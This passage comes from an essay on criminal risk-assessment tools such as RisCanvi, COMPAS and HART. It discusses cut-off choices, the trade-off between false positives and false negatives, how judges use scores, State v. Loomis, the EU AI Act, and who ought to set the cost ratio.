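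The argument for this rule begins with *favor rei*, the principle that a court should resolve doubt in the defendant's favour. Spanish prison law requires a "probability judgment" about a prisoner's future conduct as release approaches, so some doubt is unavoidable. If two equally good models disagree, the prison has no good reason to keep someone in stricter conditions just because it happened to adopt the harsher model. Prisoners also can't easily challenge the choice, since they usually can't see the scoring rule. Singh and Castillo describe their policy as a built-in appeal that gives each prisoner what a successful objection would have won. They add that both experts and lay people tend to overestimate the risk of reoffending.

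This is a good argument against arbitrary labels, but disagreement between models is only one kind of doubt. All 78 models agreed about the people whom the lowest-risk policy still labels high risk, yet about half of those people did not return to prison. A prison that resolved every doubt in the prisoner's favour would label nobody high risk. To label anyone high risk, it must decide how much doubt to accept, and the cost ratio sets that limit.

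The policy also contains a hidden cost ratio. Adding another model to the collection can lower a person's lowest score but can never raise it. A developer who collected 500 models instead of 78, or who accepted slightly less accurate ones, would produce fewer false positives and more false negatives. Because these choices look like technical settings, a prison could change them without realising that it had changed how it weighs liberty against safety.

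Part of the policy's success may come simply from lowering everybody's score. The single points system had a false positive rate of 26% on the training data and 43% on the 2019 releases, so it overestimated the newer group's risk. One likely reason is that the training data for 2015 to 2018 included people who had returned to prison but left out everyone who had not, because their five years were not yet up. ProPublica's follow-up error had the same form, but here the choice was deliberate, improved accuracy in early trials and did not affect the test data. One model with a higher cut-off might have done just as well, but Singh and Castillo compared the lowest score only with an average of the models, a randomly chosen model and the highest score.

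The case for using a prisoner's lowest score is limited to punitive decisions, and the policy produces more false negatives than the other new models. That limit is hard to apply to RisCanvi because staff also use it to plan rehabilitation, and the theory behind the tool matches the intensity of help to the level of risk. The lowest score could spare a prisoner stricter conditions but also deny them a place on a programme. Separate cut-offs for punitive and rehabilitative decisions would deal with this better than one favourable score.

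### What judges and staff do with a score

A carefully chosen cut-off has little effect if the people who make the decisions ignore it. In an interview with Hendrix (2026) in *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice*, the data scientist Ben Green says tools can meet measures of accuracy and fairness and still fail because their intended users misunderstand the output or do not want it.

A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail, and made release without a money bond the default for people at low or moderate risk. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson found that the share of defendants released rose only slightly, and that the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Albright found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override the default for black defendants at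 moderate risk than for similar white defendants. Judges who do this apply a lower risk threshold to black defendants, which an audit of the scores alone would not reveal.

Virginia gives judges a risk score when they sentence some people for non-violent felonies. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), found that higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, but found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges were often lenient with young defendants despite their high scores. Judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for mercy because young people seem less blameworthy, and a judge who does so is deliberately using a lower r for them rather than misusing the tool.

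Thompson (2022), in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*, reports that the HART tool did slightly better overall than custody sergeants in a two-year pilot in Durham. If so, a police force may gain mainly a consistent balance between false positives and false negatives from such a tool, rather than fewer errors. It loses that gain if each officer uses a different threshold for overriding the forecast.

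Prosecutors can still use a risk score against a prisoner after prison staff have overridden it. In several Catalan cases that Singh and Castillo mention, the prison's evaluators lowered a high RisCanvi score and gave their reasons, and prosecutors then cited the original score to oppose parole.

### What State v. Loomis required

The leading American decision on COMPAS at sentencing is State v. Loomis, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in July 2016, two months after *Machine Bias*. Prosecutors had charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk, and the trial judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision. Loomis argued that relying on a secret formula violated due process.

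The court upheld the sentence but restricted how judges may use the scores. A judge may not use a COMPAS score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether the community can safely supervise them. The judge must also give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Any pre-sentence report that includes a score must carry written warnings:

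- The company treats its method as a trade secret, so it does not disclose how it calculates the scores.
- The scores come from data about groups and cannot identify a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether they rate minority offenders as higher risk disproportionately.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had completed a validation study for Wisconsin.
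- Northpointe developed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

None of the warnings includes an error rate. A Wisconsin judge learns that the score may mislead, but not how often people with the same label as the defendant reoffend, how many reoffenders the tool misses, or why the cutoff between Low and Medium is where it is. Even a careful judge therefore can't tell whether to adjust the score up or down, or by how much.

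The ruling leaves each judge to decide how to weigh false positives against false negatives. This follows from the court's view that the score is only one piece of information, and it avoids giving the company's cut-offs the force of law. But two judges who read the same warnings and the same score can apply quite different thresholds without having to disclose them.

### What the EU AI Act requires

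The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates these tools more directly. Since February 2025, it has banned systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. Other systems count as "high-risk" if law enforcement authorities use them to assess the risk of reoffending, and the Act defines those authorities to include the ones that carry out criminal sentences.

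The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its training data for bias, and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the instructions for use must state. The technical documentation must explain what the system is designed to optimise and how accurate it is for particular groups. The people who oversee the system must be able to disregard or reverse its output. Singh and Castillo add that the Act requires periodic evaluation and measures against feedback loops, in which a tool's outputs distort the data that later versions learn from.

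The Act does not set a cost ratio, a maximum false positive rate or a fairness metric. RisCanvi has a false negative rate of 84% and CatBoost has one of 12%, yet the maker of either could argue that the tool's accuracy was appropriate. The Act comes closest to addressing the trade-off when it requires developers to document what a system optimises, since a developer who trained a model with equal weights would have to record that. But the documentation is mainly for regulators, and prisoners have no general right to read it.

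The Act as adopted in 2024 applied most of the high-risk duties from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as this one, so the original date may no longer hold for a tool's maker. Under the 2024 text, public authorities have until August 2030 to bring high-risk systems already in use into line, which would probably cover RisCanvi in its present form.

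### Who should choose the ratio

In practice, the people working most closely with the software have mostly set the trade-off. Northpointe set the boundaries between COMPAS's labels, ProPublica chose the cut-off for its analysis, and agency leaders decided in Philadelphia and Durham.

A vendor is badly placed to choose the cut-off because it sells the same product to jails, probation offices and courts, where errors have very different consequences, and it bears few of those consequences. It has the data to show what each cut-off would do. A county could reasonably require the vendor to provide a table of false positives and false negatives at every score, calculated from local records, and then choose the cut-off itself.

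Judges know things that no general ratio can include, such as the offence they fear and what jail would do to the defendant. But fear of public blame can distort their choice. Berk and colleagues note that American judges and parole boards have been extremely sensitive to crimes by people who have been released since the case of Willie Horton, whose offences while on leave from prison became an issue in the 1988 presidential election. The studies of bail rotas also found that judges differ in how readily they detain people.

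Agency leaders have similar incentives. Philadelphia's administrators were unusually open about their choice, but they weighed the errors from the department's point of view. Barnes and Hyatt describe a false positive largely as an unwarranted use of the department's resources. They give little attention to the probationer's time, privacy and greater risk of being caught breaking a minor rule.

Legislatures have the best claim to set the general trade-off between liberty and safety. They answer to voters, their rules apply to every courtroom, and they control the budget that determined Philadelphia's ratio. They can set a ratio without stating one, as Kentucky did by making release the default below a certain score. But they also react to notorious crimes, and people awaiting trial or on probation have little political influence. A statute also stays in force for years, while the re-arrest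 rate behind each score changes.

Russell argues for discussion among leaders, front-line staff and the communities that the system affects. This would include people who know both errors firsthand, since the neighbourhoods that lose the most people to jail often suffer the most from crime too. The discussion has no authority unless a public body agrees to act on it, and its result depends on who attends. It could also fail as Philadelphia's first attempt did, when leaders chose a ratio before seeing its effects and dropped it once they saw how many people the model would flag.

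That episode suggests asking people to compare the results of two cut-offs. Few have a considered view on whether r should be 3 or 6, but most can say whether catching 77 more people who will return to prison is worth wrongly labelling 200 more who will not. A legislature could decide which decisions may use a score and set outer limits on the trade-off. A local body that includes representatives of defendants and victims could then pick a cut-off within those limits from a table of real results, publish its reasons and review them when new data arrive. Judges could still depart from the cut-off in individual cases if they put their reasons on the record.

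*Algorithmic Risk Assessment Policing Models* (Oswald, Grace, Urwin and Barnes, 2017), co-written by HART's designer, Geoffrey Barnes, suggests two further safeguards. The first is that police use unproven tools only under controls and for a limited period, after which a force would have to justify its choices again. The second is that algorithms have no influence on some decisions because they affect people so seriously. Anyone who holds that the state may never detain a person for a predicted crime will count pretrial detention among those decisions, and will deny that any of these bodies should be choosing a ratio of false positives to false negatives for it.
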